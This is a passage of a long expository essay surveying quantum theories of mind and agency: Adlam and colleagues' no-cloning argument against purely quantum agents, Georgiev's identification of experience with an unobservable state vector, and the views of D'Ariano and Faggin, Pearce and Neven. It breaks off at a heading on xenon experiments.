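In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) start from what a mind has to do rather than from the physics of tissue. They call a system purely quantum if it evolves under the Schrödinger equation without decoherence or collapse, and so has no preferred basis. For most of the argument, they assume that the system's surroundings are also purely quantum.

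They set three conditions for agency. An agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. Their example is a choice between walking to campus and taking the bus. If the chance of rain is 80 per cent, getting wet is worth −10 and exercise is worth +5, then the expected value of walking is

(0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3,

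and the agent should take the bus if it scores higher. To compare the two, the agent has to run the same model forward twice, once for each action, which requires two copies of the model.

The no-cloning theorem makes the first condition difficult to meet, because an agent with no preferred basis cannot copy an unknown state from its surroundings. It can swap the state into its own memory, but then the state is no longer outside, and modelling it gives no information about the consequences of acting on what remains. The exception is an environment that contains many systems in the same state.

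The second condition requires more copies. The agent could try one action on its model, undo the trial and then try the other, but undoing the trial erases the result. Saving the result first would disturb the model unless its possible states were orthogonal. Imperfect copying is possible, but the best machine that treats all states alike produces M copies of a two-level system with fidelity

(2M + 1)/(3M).

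Fidelity here is the probability that a copy passes a test for the original state. It is 83 per cent for two copies and 70 per cent for ten, and it approaches 67 per cent as the number of copies grows. The models therefore get worse as the agent considers more options, though they remain better than a state chosen at random, which would score 50 per cent on average.

Even unlimited perfect copies would not satisfy the third condition. Suppose the agent wants to turn an unknown state |ψ⟩ into |0⟩. It tries action U₁ on one copy and U₂ on another, and obtains

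(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(c|0⟩ + d|1⟩).

It should now apply the more successful action to a third copy. For definite results the rule is simple: apply U₁ after |0⟩|1⟩ and U₂ after |1⟩|0⟩. But linearity then determines what happens in every other case. The final state contains

ad|0⟩|1⟩U₁|ψ⟩ + bc|1⟩|0⟩U₂|ψ⟩,

along with terms for ties, so the third copy usually ends up entangled with the trial results and the agent has not performed any single action.

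Adlam and colleagues consider a state that already has a 75 per cent chance of passing as |0⟩. The agent can leave it alone or exchange |0⟩ and |1⟩. It would do better to leave the state alone than to deliberate, because their deliberating circuit, which blends the two actions when there is a tie, succeeds only 62.5 per cent of the time. They also tested four circuits on 26 starting states and found average success rates of 66 to 69 per cent. With perfect copies, a circuit that tried only one action did as well as one that compared two. They leave open whether better designs exist.

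A preferred basis removes all three obstacles. If decoherence keeps everything nearby in either |0⟩ or |1⟩, one fixed operation can copy any state the agent meets, as often as necessary, without changing the original. For a system in |1⟩, the trials show that leaving it alone fails and exchanging the states succeeds. The results are definite, so the agent makes the exchange and reaches its goal every time.

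The result depends on how agency is defined. Applying one fixed response to each input requires no copies, so a purely quantum system could do it exactly. Adlam and colleagues do not count this as deliberation, and they argue that no list of stored responses could cover a complex environment. Their result also allows for agents in Everett's theory, who live in decohered branches.

Brains have a preferred basis too, so applying the result to quantum theories of mind requires a further argument. Adlam and colleagues pose a dilemma. If a quantum process in the brain lacks information about the basis of its inputs, it cannot deliberate. If it has that information and uses it as their successful circuit does, its quantum features seem redundant. The second half is weaker, because a quantum computer takes inputs in a known basis, uses interference during the calculation and returns an answer in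 the known basis. Adlam and colleagues reply that a fully coherent agent would still need internal resources to store information about that basis. This is a serious burden for a purely quantum agent, but a brain with both quantum and classical parts could store that information in the classical ones.

### Whether the neural network is the observer

Zeh accepts Tegmark's finding that processes in neurons are effectively classical, and agrees that classical models seem able to describe the objective aspects of human thought and behaviour. But he doubts that we know where the observer is. A measurement passes along a chain from the object through the instrument, the eye and the nerves, and *Basic Concepts and their Interpretation* (Zeh 2003) notes that no one has precisely located consciousness in the brain. The whole neural network might therefore be as external to the final observer as the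 retina is. If so, the network's classical behaviour would not settle what that observer is like.

Zeh himself grants that, because of Tegmark's arguments, the problem may no longer affect a theory of what can be observed objectively. Tegmark's point about communication also applies, since whatever carries consciousness must interact with neurons if people are to perceive anything through their senses. If the carrier gets its information about the world only from the network's records, that information is limited to the observables those records contain. Its information about a spike would then be classical even if the carrier were not. These arguments don't identify the carrier, however. Zeh assigns a separate mind to each branch and still needs some physical system for those minds to belong to.

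### Whether memory and action reach experience

Supporters of quantum-state accounts can accept most of this and still deny that it applies to experience. Georgiev and the physicists Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and Federico Faggin hold that an experience is a quantum state that cannot be cloned, which they say explains why nobody else can observe it. On this view, memory and deliberation could be classical even if experience is not.

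Adlam and colleagues reply that people deliberate about what they experience, so information has to get from the experience into memory. D'Ariano and Faggin suggest that the brain prepares the state many times over, measures the copies and stores an estimate. But if the state is unknown, copying it violates the no-cloning theorem. If it always belongs to a fixed basis, it can easily be copied, and the explanation of privacy fails. Adlam and colleagues also point out that deliberating and choosing feel like something. A theory that makes choice classical and experience quantum has to explain how the feeling stays correlated with the choice.

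One way around the copying problem is to suppose that the brain measures each experience once and remembers only the result. This fits the ordinary observation that memories are less detailed than the experiences they are about. However, any feature of the quantum state that did not affect the results would not affect what a person later remembered or reported, so introspective reports could not be evidence for that feature.

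The classical view is also incomplete, because decoherence explains which states a brain can remember but not why remembering or tasting feels like anything. Tegmark explicitly assumes that consciousness is the same thing as certain brain processes, and Zurek makes a similar assumption. In the case of Nagel's patient, Zurek's position implies that the surroundings hold copies of everything the patient's neurons record about the chocolate, so the taste is private only because nobody can read the copies. Georgiev takes the same privacy as evidence that the taste was never among the records.

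## The view that the mind is a quantum state and the brain is its measured appearance

Danko Georgiev, of the Medical University of Varna in Bulgaria, also treats the brain that a surgeon sees as a set of classical records, but he thinks the records describe something that is not classical. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness* (Georgiev, 2025) identifies first-person experience with an unobservable state vector in the brain. On this view, the anatomical brain is a construct of classical bits that the environment obtains by measuring one set of commuting observables.

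### Producing a mind and being one

The hard problem, a term from the philosopher David Chalmers, is to explain why the brain's information processing comes with any experience. Georgiev thinks the problem arises only for theories in which the brain produces experience, which he calls functionalism. In these theories, the particles in the brain feel nothing, the equations that govern them do not include experience, and experience begins when the brain performs the right function. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) describes a similar idea, that consciousness arises from complex computations at synapses, as the prevailing assumption in science and philosophy.

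Georgiev proposes instead that the equations of physics already describe experience, a view he calls reductionism. He illustrates the difference with a water molecule that moves through three positions in the brain. If neither the molecule nor the space around it has any feelings, the same movement could occur without producing an experience, so it is hard to see why it should produce one. But if the three positions are themselves the feelings of happiness, surprise and sadness, then the movement is a change of feeling, and there is no need to explain how it produces one.

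The example does not explain why the first position is happiness and not sadness. Georgiev accepts this limit and argues in *Inner privacy of conscious experiences and quantum information* (2019) that no physical law could specify what a given state feels like, because people can communicate laws to one another but not feelings.

To explain how a mind can look like a brain, Georgiev compares the mind to Mount Fuji and the brain to a map of it. The map gives the mountain's height and location in a form that anyone can copy, but it did not produce the mountain. Similarly, "activation of certain neurons" describes a pain as it looks from outside. The symbol |ψ⟩ is also part of the map, since it is only the physicist's way of representing an experience. Anything that affects its surroundings must have some outward appearance, and Georgiev attributes the brain's particular shape to accidents of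 evolution.

A classical physicist could accept this comparison and identify the mind with the brain's classical state, so Georgiev needs separate arguments against classical minds.

### Whether a classical mind could affect anything

Georgiev (2023), in *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world*, presents one of these arguments as a theorem. Let Φ be the physical state of a brain and Ψ the experience it produces. In classical physics, the present state of the brain and its surroundings determines every later state, and Ψ does not appear in the equations. Georgiev calculates the brain's future twice, first assuming that it produces experiences and then assuming that it does not. Both calculations give the same result, so

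Φ(with experience) − Φ(without experience) = 0.

Georgiev considers it absurd that experience would make no difference and that natural selection could not have favoured it. He points to prehistoric cave paintings, whose anatomical accuracy suggests to him that the painters' experiences of animals guided their hands.

The proof assumes that Φ and Ψ are different things. Identity theorists, who hold that a pain is a physical state of the brain, reject the second calculation because removing the pain would change Φ. Similarly, the temperature of a gas does not appear in the equations for individual molecules, but nobody could remove the heat while leaving every molecule's motion unchanged, and hot gas can still cause burns. Many functionalists would also object, since they define a mental state by its role in causing behaviour rather than as an extra product.

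Georgiev's second theorem states that if the mind and the classical brain are identical, then the mind affects the world. He still rejects identity theory, partly because a deterministic mind could not have acted otherwise.

A quantum measurement has several possible outcomes, and Georgiev regards the one that occurs as the mind's choice. He measures the amount of free will in a choice by its entropy, −Σp log₂p, where p is the probability of each option. Two equally likely options give 1 bit, odds of three to one give 0.81 bits, and an outcome that is certain gives 0 bits. By this measure, an electron whose spin is equally likely to be up or down has more free will than a person who is sure what to do. Georgiev accepts that learning which action brings a reward reduces free will in this sense. But the formula measures only unpredictability, so its value is the same whether a mind chose the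 outcome or it happened by chance.

In Georgiev's theory, the mind can act because it is identified with a physical state. The same is true in the classical version, so this power also doesn't come from quantum theory. He needs collapse to be real, because without it the quantum state would evolve deterministically under the Schrödinger equation and his two theorems about classical minds would apply again. According to the BJPS Review of Books' review of *Consciousness and Quantum Mechanics*, theories of this kind have to set the strength of collapse in a somewhat ad hoc way.

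### The argument from privacy

Georgiev's other objection to classical minds is that experience is private. In his 2019 paper, he says this means experiences are both unobservable and incommunicable. Someone deaf from birth could watch every nerve impulse in a concertgoer's brain and work out that the person was hearing music, without learning what music sounds like. Likewise, telling a blind person about an obstacle does not make that person see it.

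Georgiev argues that classical physics includes nothing that exists but cannot be observed. In principle, an observer can measure every property of a classical system and record the results as bits. If experiences exist and nobody can observe them, they cannot be classical states. Quantum physics does include something unobservable, because no measurement on a single system can reveal its unknown state vector. Georgiev proposes that the experience and the state vector are the same thing.

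The last step is the weakest, because two things can share a property without being identical. Georgiev acknowledges that experiences and quantum states seem to be unobservable for different reasons. The mathematics implies that quantum states are unobservable, whereas people learn that experiences are unobservable from dealing with one another. He presents the identification as a hypothesis worth exploring, which may turn out to be incomplete.

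### The observable brain and the counterfactual brain

If the mind is a state vector, Georgiev still has to explain what the surgeon sees. Anyone studying a brain could measure any of uncountably many observables, but at any instant only one commuting subset of them can have measured values. In the 2025 paper, Georgiev calls this subset the observable brain. The counterfactual brain consists of all the observables that someone could have measured at that instant but didn't.

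The two-level neuron has an observable for every direction along which one could measure a spin. If the environment measures Z, the observable brain contains a spike or a silence, while X and every direction in between belong to the counterfactual brain. Georgiev does not think the unmeasured observables have hidden values. He cites the Kochen–Specker theorem, which shows that the observables of a system with three or more levels cannot all have values in advance that are independent of what else an experimenter measures. He concludes that a measurement creates its outcome, so the observable brain is a record of choices the mind has already made.

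The environment's records depend on which commuting subset it measures. For two neurons, one such subset consists of Z₁ and Z₂, which give the firing of each neuron separately. Another consists of the products Z₁Z₂ and X₁X₂, which commute because swapping the order of Z and X reverses the sign once for each neuron, and the two reversals cancel. Both subsets provide two bits. But if the environment measured the second one, its records would show whether the neurons were doing the same thing and never whether either had fired, so an electrophysiologist would have no recordings of individual cells.

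Georgiev asserts that the environment measures a single commuting subset, but he does not model how that subset is selected. In the 2023 paper he writes that the environment will typically fix the measured observable, and in his example he stipulates that the environment measures spin along z.

Einselection can supply the missing model. Suppose the energy of interaction between the two neurons and their surroundings is

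H_int = Z₁B₁ + Z₂B₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are operators on the environment. By the pointer condition, the firing of each neuron can leave lasting records, whereas X₁X₂, which does not commute with H_int, cannot. The position-dependent forces in brain tissue have roughly this form. Einselection therefore explains part of the brain's appearance that Georgiev leaves to evolution. Natural selection may account for the two hemispheres, but any mind whose parts interact through such forces would look from outside like matter arranged in space.

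It also improves on Georgiev's explanation of why scientists agree about the brain. In his 2020 paper on the mind–brain problem, he attributes this agreement to the irreversibility of the mind's choices. But irreversibility is not enough, because observers can agree independently only if there are many readable copies of the same information, as quantum Darwinism describes.

Georgiev has emphasized different sources for the records over time. Early on, the 2020 paper describes the observable brain as the record of measurements made with brain imaging devices. Its conclusion adds muscles and glands, which respond to nerve impulses, and glial cells, which regulate the chemicals around neurons. The abstract of the 2025 paper refers simply to measurement by the environment, an idea he had already mentioned in 2019. An advantage of this version is that a brain still has an observable side even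 if nobody has scanned it.

But an environment that constantly measures the brain also constantly becomes entangled with it. An entangled brain has a reduced state but no state vector of its own, and Georgiev identifies minds only with state vectors. Einselection therefore supports his account of the observable brain but makes his account of the mind harder to maintain. It also does not favour him over Zurek, who expects the same records without identifying the mind with an unobservable state.

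### How much an observer can learn

Georgiev uses a theorem that Alexander Holevo published in 1973 to explain why people can describe their experiences only in part. Imagine that someone prepares a quantum system in one of several states, choosing state ρₖ with probability pₖ. An observer knows the list of states and their probabilities, but not which state was chosen. Whatever the observer measures, the information gained about k cannot exceed

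χ = S(Σpₖρₖ) − ΣpₖS(ρₖ),

where S is the entropy in bits of a density matrix. The first term is the entropy of the average state, and the second is the average entropy of the individual states.

For n qubits, the largest possible value is n bits. Together they have 2ⁿ orthogonal states. If all of these are equally likely, the average density matrix has 2ⁿ diagonal entries of 1/2ⁿ and zeros elsewhere. Its entropy is

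−2ⁿ × (1/2ⁿ) × log₂(1/2ⁿ) = n.

Each individual state is a state vector and has zero entropy, so the second term is zero and χ = n. No other choice of states gives a larger χ, because n is the maximum entropy of a system with 2ⁿ levels.

Three two-level neurons, for example, have eight firing patterns, and their state vector has eight complex amplitudes, but an observer can learn at most three bits from them. For 100 neurons, the limit is 100 bits, while the state vector has about 10³⁰ amplitudes. Using more states does not raise the limit. If someone prepares a single neuron in |F⟩, |R⟩, |+⟩ or |−⟩ with equal probability, specifying the choice takes two bits, but χ is one bit. An electrode that measures Z yields half a bit on average, because it gives the correct result for |F⟩ and |R⟩ and a random result for the other two.

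Georgiev applies this to a puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein. If experiences were completely private, it would be hard to see how children could learn what the word "pain" means. Georgiev replies that an experience has an accessible part, which people can put into words, and a part they cannot. The accessible part lets people sort experiences into kinds and name the circumstances in which they occur. For example, someone can explain pain as the feeling of hitting a finger with a hammer, and anyone who can feel pain in that finger will understand.

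A person can label experiences with complete reliability only if the experiences correspond to orthogonal states. Suppose that one experience were the state |F⟩, another were |+⟩, and the two were equally likely. Holevo's bound would be 0.60 bits, and even the best possible measurement would misidentify the state 15 per cent of the time. Georgiev concludes that a person could not reliably report which experience they had, because an observer could use the report to reliably distinguish states that no measurement can reliably distinguish.

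The copying problem that Adlam and colleagues raise applies here too. If people can reliably tell red from yellow, the two experiences must correspond to nearly orthogonal states, which a fixed process can copy. The quantum features that make an experience private therefore lie almost entirely in the part that nobody can report. Georgiev agrees that some thoughts have no quantum protection. He warns that because inner speech consists of words, an eavesdropper could intercept the neural signals for those words before the person speaks.

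The size of the bound does not explain why colours are so hard to describe either. Georgiev estimates that the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. If each counted as one qubit, then by Holevo's theorem an observer could extract up to two gigabytes from one instant of brain activity. That is far more than anyone could say about a rose, yet no number of bits seems enough to convey what red looks like to someone who has never seen it.

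### Whether quantum states are private in the right way

The theorems about quantum privacy apply to unknown states. An experimenter who prepares an electron in |+⟩ knows its state vector exactly and can tell a colleague what it is. Experience seems to be private in a stronger sense. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who learns every physical fact about colour vision while living in a black-and-white room. When she first sees a red rose, she seems to learn something new. Adding the state vector of someone else's brain to her textbooks would not obviously change that.

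Georgiev could reply that a written state vector only describes a quantum state, and that Mary's books don't contain the state itself. But a written description of a classical brain isn't the brain either. If the difference between having a description and being in the state described explains what Mary lacks, it does so equally well in classical physics.

Georgiev rejects this reply. He argues that if Mary's memory of red were classical information, the books could have contained it, and reading them would have told her what red looks like. However, his own theory treats memories as classical records that act as instructions for returning the brain to an earlier kind of state, and he adds that such instructions would not work in a brain that had never had the experience. A classical identity theorist can explain in the same way why Mary's books were not enough.

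Another difficulty is that an electron's unknown state is just as private as a brain's. Georgiev accepts the implication that all quantum systems have elementary experiences, a form of panpsychism. In the 2020 paper he suggests that clusters of entangled water molecules have minds that last a few trillionths of a second. He also says that a living brain is how a human mind looks from outside, while a brain blended into a uniform paste is how a collection of random, memoryless experiences looks.

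Privacy therefore cannot distinguish human minds from other matter. Georgiev instead distinguishes them by their memory and organisation, and cites newborn babies and people with dementia as evidence that experience can exist without a developed memory or sense of self. This is reasonable, but on his account retrievable memories are classical records, so much of what makes a mind recognisably human is on the observable side of his division.

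Georgiev also has to explain how the experiences of particles combine into one person's experience, which philosophers call the combination problem. The reviewer of *Panpsychism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews recalls wondering decades earlier how consciousness in fundamental physical things could help explain the reviewer's own, and notes that panpsychists are still dealing with the question. Georgiev answers that entanglement binds the parts of a mind together.

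### Whether a state vector could be an experience

Georgiev's identification also requires the state vector to be physically real. Some physicists think it summarises what a person expects to observe. In QBism, the best-known view of this kind, two people with different information can correctly assign different state vectors to the same patient's brain. Neither vector could be the patient's experience, which does not depend on what other people know. QBists can easily explain why nobody observes a state vector, since they think it is no more a part of the brain than a forecaster's probability of rain is a part of the clouds.

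A theorem that Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph published in 2012 supports Georgiev's realism about the state vector. The theorem assumes that each system has a real physical state and that systems prepared separately have independent states. Under these assumptions, two different state vectors can never correspond to the same physical state, so the vector cannot be mere information about an underlying reality. QBists avoid this conclusion by rejecting the assumption that such an underlying state explains the outcomes.

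Even if the state vector is real, its structure may not match that of experience. Red looks more like crimson than like yellow, and not at all like the taste of chocolate. If a person can reliably distinguish all four experiences, they correspond to nearly orthogonal states. The overlaps between these states are all near zero, so they don't show that red and crimson are similar. Explaining the similarity requires something else, such as which neurons fire in each state, and this information comes from the observable brain.

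Georgiev suggests that physics should distinguish conscious states by the probabilities they give to different courses of action. But |+⟩ and |−⟩ lead to identical behaviour if the environment measures Z before anything else happens, so these probabilities cannot distinguish them. The theory implies that they are different experiences but gives no way to determine how they differ. Georgiev does not expect physics to describe what each state feels like, because he argues that this cannot be communicated. But people can communicate how similar colours are, so his argument does not justify leaving that similarity unexplained.

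### Anaesthesia without unconsciousness

In the 2025 paper, Georgiev writes that the particles in a brain remain sentient and that nothing can turn their experiences off. But general anaesthesia appears to do so, and he relied on this at the start of the 2020 paper, where he argued that the mind and the observable brain cannot be identical because an anaesthetic erases consciousness while the visual cortex still responds to light.

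Later in the same paper he offers a different interpretation, that anaesthetics break a mind into a vast number of separate pieces. He compares this to surgery that cuts the connection between the two hemispheres, which he believes creates two minds, except that the drug's effect is reversible. This interpretation makes anaesthesia consistent with permanent experience. It also weakens the earlier objection to classical identity theories, because their supporters could likewise suggest that anaesthetics break up the patterns of activity that constitute a mind.

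Neurons release chemical transmitters when proteins called SNAREs zip together and fuse a small packet of transmitter with the cell's membrane. In Georgiev's model, a quantum excitation has to tunnel through an energy barrier to trigger this process. He proposes that anaesthetics raise the barrier, trapping the excitations and preventing them from becoming entangled with the rest of the brain.

Good evidence suggests that one of these proteins, syntaxin, is involved. Inhaled anaesthetics such as isoflurane bind to it and reduce the release of excitatory transmitters. Animals with a mutation that shortens syntaxin need higher doses of isoflurane and recover from it faster. But drugs that reduce transmitter release would also disrupt communication between neurons in a purely classical brain, so these results do not show that entanglement matters. Supporters of quantum-state accounts also disagree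 about where anaesthetics act. Wiest, in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, argues that inhaled anaesthetics act on microtubules, protein tubes in the cell's internal skeleton.

Patients cannot settle the question by describing what happened, because someone whose mind split into tiny, memoryless fragments would give the same report on waking as someone who had experienced nothing. To test Georgiev's proposal, researchers would have to detect entanglement between these proteins in a conscious brain and show that it disappears under anaesthesia.

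### What a classical device cannot copy

Quantum resource theory measures how much entanglement or other quantum features a system has, and assigns classical systems a value of zero. Georgiev also infers from this that no classical device can replicate the features that quantum theorems give to consciousness. This is correct as a statement about those features. For instance, anyone can copy the contents of a classical memory, so it cannot have the privacy of an unknown quantum state.

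In the 2023 paper, Georgiev extends this to uploading a mind to a silicon chip. He imagines transferring the complete quantum state of a neuron's potassium channel to the chip. That state gives zero probability of finding silicon atoms, so a chip in that state would no longer be silicon but a potassium channel. A perfect copy of the whole brain's state would likewise be a brain.

People who believe in uploading do not usually propose to copy a brain in this sense. They rely on something like Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, the principle that any system with the same functional organisation as a brain has the same experiences. Georgiev (2019), in *Chalmers' principle of organizational invariance makes consciousness fundamental but meaningless spectator*, rejects the principle because he thinks it would mean that consciousness has no effects. The potassium channel example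 is not an independent argument against the principle, since the example matters only to someone who already identifies the mind with the complete quantum state.

The claim about classical devices also does not rule out a computer that behaves like a person. Georgiev writes that classical computers cannot run quantum algorithms. However, classical computers can simulate those algorithms, although the computing resources needed generally grow very quickly with the number of qubits. A large enough classical computer with a source of random numbers could calculate the Born probabilities for a model of the brain and produce outputs with the same statistics. On Georgiev's theory, the computer would still not have the brain's experiences.

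The computer could still have some experiences, because silicon chips consist of quantum particles and Georgiev attributes elementary experiences to all such particles. His theory implies only that running the right program would not combine these experiences into the simulated person's mind. A quantum computer would have the resources he finds missing in classical devices, so his argument from quantum resources does not restrict complex minds to living tissue.

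## Other accounts that place experience in quantum states

D'Ariano and Faggin, the philosopher David Pearce, and a group led by Hartmut Neven of Google Quantum AI hold versions of Georgiev's view that the classical brain is the outward appearance of a quantum mind. They disagree about which quantum states are experiences and how long an experience lasts.

### Experience as a pure state

D'Ariano and Faggin (2020) propose in *Hard Problem and Free Will* that experience is a basic property of information, so that a system experiences its own information and what happens to it. Like Georgiev, they infer from the privacy of experience that this information is quantum. They add that the state of a conscious system must be pure, meaning that a state vector describes it completely.

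Their reason is that a person has one definite experience at a time, not a probability distribution over several. Someone who sees a coin too blurred to tell heads from tails still has a definite experience of a blurred coin. The probability of one half describes what that person knows about the coin. Similarly, an outsider can assign only probabilities to another person's experiences, and so describes that person's mind with a density matrix that is usually mixed.

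This argument rests on the premise that every mixed state represents someone's ignorance, but improper mixtures come from entanglement instead. Unless a mind already has a state of its own, the definiteness of experience doesn't show that the mind is in a pure state. A classical pattern of neural firing would also be definite.

To keep the mind in a pure state, D'Ariano and Faggin require each change in it to have a single outcome. If the mind starts in |ω⟩, outcome F takes it to O_F|ω⟩, where O_F is the operator for that outcome. The squared length of O_F|ω⟩ is the probability of F. They identify F with an act of free will, which the mind knows and outsiders cannot predict. The Schrödinger equation does not produce single outcomes, so they treat both quantum and classical information as basic.

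In their theory, the quantum state holds an experience for about a second, while long-term memory is classical and, by Holevo's bound, can take at most one bit from each qubit. They think few qubits are involved, because people who glance at an unfamiliar scene for a second can answer only about a dozen yes-or-no questions better than chance. If the mind has d levels and the brain prepares the same state M times for storage, the best average fidelity between the experience and the later recollection is

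(M + 1)/(M + d).

Twelve qubits have 4,096 levels. A single preparation would give a fidelity of 0.05 per cent, and reaching 50 per cent would take 4,094 preparations. D'Ariano and Faggin interpret the number of preparations, M, as attention and suggest using memory experiments to estimate the number of levels, d. But these experiments could not show that experience is quantum, because a classical memory with limited space also loses detail.

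They also use purity to decide where one mind ends and another begins. Two entangled systems each have a mixed reduced state, so neither can be a mind by itself, though the pair can be. Two systems with separate state vectors are two minds. A mind can exchange only classical information with its surroundings, because a quantum interaction would make it part of a larger mind. This condition is hard to meet in a brain, which is full of warm water and moving ions.

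### The binding problem

Pearce starts from a different feature of experience, its unity. Some neurons in the visual system respond to edges, and others to colour, shape or movement, yet a person sees one red ball rolling past. The binding problem is to explain how activity in separate cells becomes the experience of a single object, and how all the objects someone sees belong to one field of view. Brain damage can disrupt this unity, as in simultanagnosia, where people see only one object at a time.

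One common proposal is that neurons bind features by firing in synchrony. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, Pearce replies that if many people felt a pinprick at the same moment, their pains would not combine into a giant mind in agony. He sees no reason why separate neurons firing in synchrony should combine into a single mind either.

The comparison works only if each neuron has an experience of its own. Pearce believes it does, because he thinks experience is the intrinsic nature of everything physics describes. Someone who thinks single neurons feel nothing does not have to explain how small experiences combine, and can agree with Tegmark that a unified experience is a pattern in the whole network. However, this does not explain why the pattern feels like anything.

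Pearce's solution is that a superposition spanning many neurons is one physical state rather than a collection of parts. D'Ariano and Faggin also rely on entanglement, as does Neven. He told New Scientist that entanglement is "the only true binding agent we have in physics", according to Closer To Truth's *Neven's Quantum Superposition Formation*.

But entanglement does not connect the features of an object in the way these theories need. Suppose one neuron fires for red and another for round. When someone sees a red ball, both fire, and their state is |F⟩|F⟩, which is not entangled. An entangled state would be

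(|F⟩|F⟩ + |R⟩|R⟩)/√2,

which combines two alternatives, one with both neurons firing and one with both at rest. Electrodes would find silence half the time.

D'Ariano and Faggin's own illustration has the same difficulty. They combine a red arrow pointing up with a green arrow pointing down:

(|up⟩|red⟩ + |down⟩|green⟩)/√2.

They say this would be an entirely new experience, different from seeing a yellow arrow pointing right, their example of separate superpositions of direction and colour. But an ordinary red arrow pointing up is |up⟩|red⟩, and by their rule that state belongs to two minds, one for the direction and one for the colour, unless an interaction is joining them. Entanglement therefore doesn't account for the familiar experience of seeing a red arrow pointing up, although it does account for one that nobody recognises.

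A supporter could reply that a firing neuron has an enormous number of possible microscopic arrangements, and that the arrangements of the two neurons could be entangled while both fire. This would fit the recordings, but it would not explain why entanglement between ions in two cells should make redness and roundness belong to the same ball.

### Pearce's femtosecond minds

Pearce assumes that the Schrödinger equation applies without exception, so collapse never happens. Superpositions of whole neurons must then occur in the brain, even if they decohere in less than a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). Pearce proposes that each of these superpositions, which most neuroscientists would dismiss as noise, is a moment of unified experience, and that a mind is a rapid succession of these moments. Decoherence ends each moment, a process he describes as "phenomenal unbinding".

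Pearce estimates from Tegmark's calculations that the brain goes through between 10¹³ and more than 10²⁰ of these states per second. He compares them to the frames of a film, which looks continuous at only 24 frames per second. Even at his lowest rate, an instrument that resolves a millisecond would blend ten billion states. He thinks this is why neurons look like discrete classical cells under a microscope.

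Pearce considers the objection that a state this brief cannot support perception. People perceive events after a delay of around a tenth of a second, and a single spike lasts about a trillion femtoseconds. He answers that no single frame has to do everything perception requires. In his account, signals from the senses select which superpositions occur, while ordinary neural networks handle learning and memory on longer timescales.

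This deals with the delay, but the classical network still carries out perception. Pearce also needs the superpositions to affect behaviour, because he thinks natural selection favoured them. In his example, a grazing animal that can see even one lion as a single object will outlive a herd that sees none. For a superposition to help the animal, the phase relation between its alternatives would have to affect which neurons fire, and do so before decoherence removes that relation.

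Pearce appeals to Zurek's quantum Darwinism to explain how such superpositions could be selected. In that theory, however, the environment preserves pointer states, such as a neuron's firing and resting states, and eliminates superpositions of them.

Distance is a further problem. Neurons become entangled by interacting, either directly or through something that passes between them. In a femtosecond, light travels only 0.3 micrometres, much less than the width of a neuron's cell body. Neurons that respond to colour can be centimetres from those that respond to movement, and light takes 100,000 femtoseconds to travel three centimetres. If the neurons' superpositions last less than a femtosecond, they will decohere long before any interaction could connect the two regions.

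### The interferometry test

Pearce proposes an experiment that could refute his account. Researchers would grow a network of neurons in a dish, train it to recognise several inputs, and identify which neurons fire together for each one. They would then look for interference between states of those neurons on timescales below a femtosecond.

He predicts interference involving exactly the neurons that fire together for the input. If there were no interference, the Schrödinger equation would have failed and his theory would be false. His theory would also be false if the interference involved an unrelated set of neurons, since the superpositions would then be the noise that his critics expect.

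Nobody can perform this experiment yet. Pearce cites interference experiments with molecules of 60 or 70 carbon atoms sent through a grating. A working neural network has far more moving parts, and cooling it to slow decoherence would stop it from working. Pearce does not describe an instrument that could measure the required interference in whole neurons. Without one, a failure to find interference could simply mean that the equipment was not sensitive enough.

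The experiment could refute Pearce's theory more convincingly than it could confirm it. Firing moves ions across the membrane, so firing neurons might well produce different interference from resting ones even if experience had nothing to do with it.

### Experience when a superposition forms

In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) begin with Penrose's proposal that a conscious moment occurs when gravity makes a superposition collapse. They drop gravity and collapse, adopt Everett's theory, and propose that a conscious moment occurs when a superposition forms.

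Their argument against Penrose involves three distant qubits in the entangled state (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2. Suppose someone measures one of them and the state collapses. If only the first qubit to be measured has an experience, the account conflicts with relativity, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which measurement came first. If all three have an experience at once, the person measuring could use the timing to send a message faster than light.

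In the published peer review of *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, a reviewer objected that entanglement cannot carry messages. Neven and colleagues replied that this is true in standard quantum mechanics, but that Penrose's theory adds something to the standard theory. Their reply works only if someone at the other end could detect the experience, which nobody could do if the distant qubit felt something but behaved exactly as before.

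In their own theory, a system experiences only definite states. If three qubits change from |000⟩ to |111⟩, no superposition forms and there is no experience. If they change to

α|100⟩ + β|010⟩ + γ|001⟩,

then the system experiences one of the three patterns, with probabilities |α|², |β|² and |γ|². All three occur, each for a different version of the system. If each qubit instead enters its own superposition without becoming entangled with the others, there are three separate experiences.

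Whether a superposition has formed depends on the basis. A neuron that goes from |R⟩ to |+⟩ enters a superposition of firing and resting, but in the basis of |+⟩ and |−⟩, the same change takes it out of a superposition. The reviewer raised this problem too. Neven and colleagues answer that interactions select a preferred basis, and they cite Zurek's pointer states and a similar proposal by the physicist David Deutsch. But Zurek's method requires an environment that monitors the system, so it gives the least guidance for well-isolated qubits, whose superpositions last longest.

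### Linking a brain to a quantum computer

The most ambitious experiment that Neven and colleagues propose would entangle part of a person's brain with a quantum processor. If the brain system has N levels and the processor has M, the combined system has N × M. The theory predicts that superpositions in this larger system would give the person richer experiences, which would take more bits to describe. Researchers would look for correlations between the person's reports of how they felt and measurements of the qubits.

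A richer report would be hard to attribute to entanglement. Once the link is idle, everything the person says depends on the brain's reduced state. That state is the same whether the brain is entangled with the processor or the processor has pushed the brain at random into one of several states. Keeping the link active could change the reports, but so could an ordinary electronic implant that sent the brain more information.

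A preliminary experiment would connect two qubits to a piece of biological material, such as a protein or a single nerve cell, but not to each other. If the qubits became entangled, the material must have carried the entanglement and would need a quantum description. This would help identify parts of a cell that could serve as qubits, but it would not show that those parts have experiences.

The team is starting with xenon. Neven's co-author Christof Koch does not expect to see the team's larger goal achieved in his lifetime, according to the Allen Institute's *Quantum mechanics and the puzzle of human consciousness*.

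### The xenon experiments

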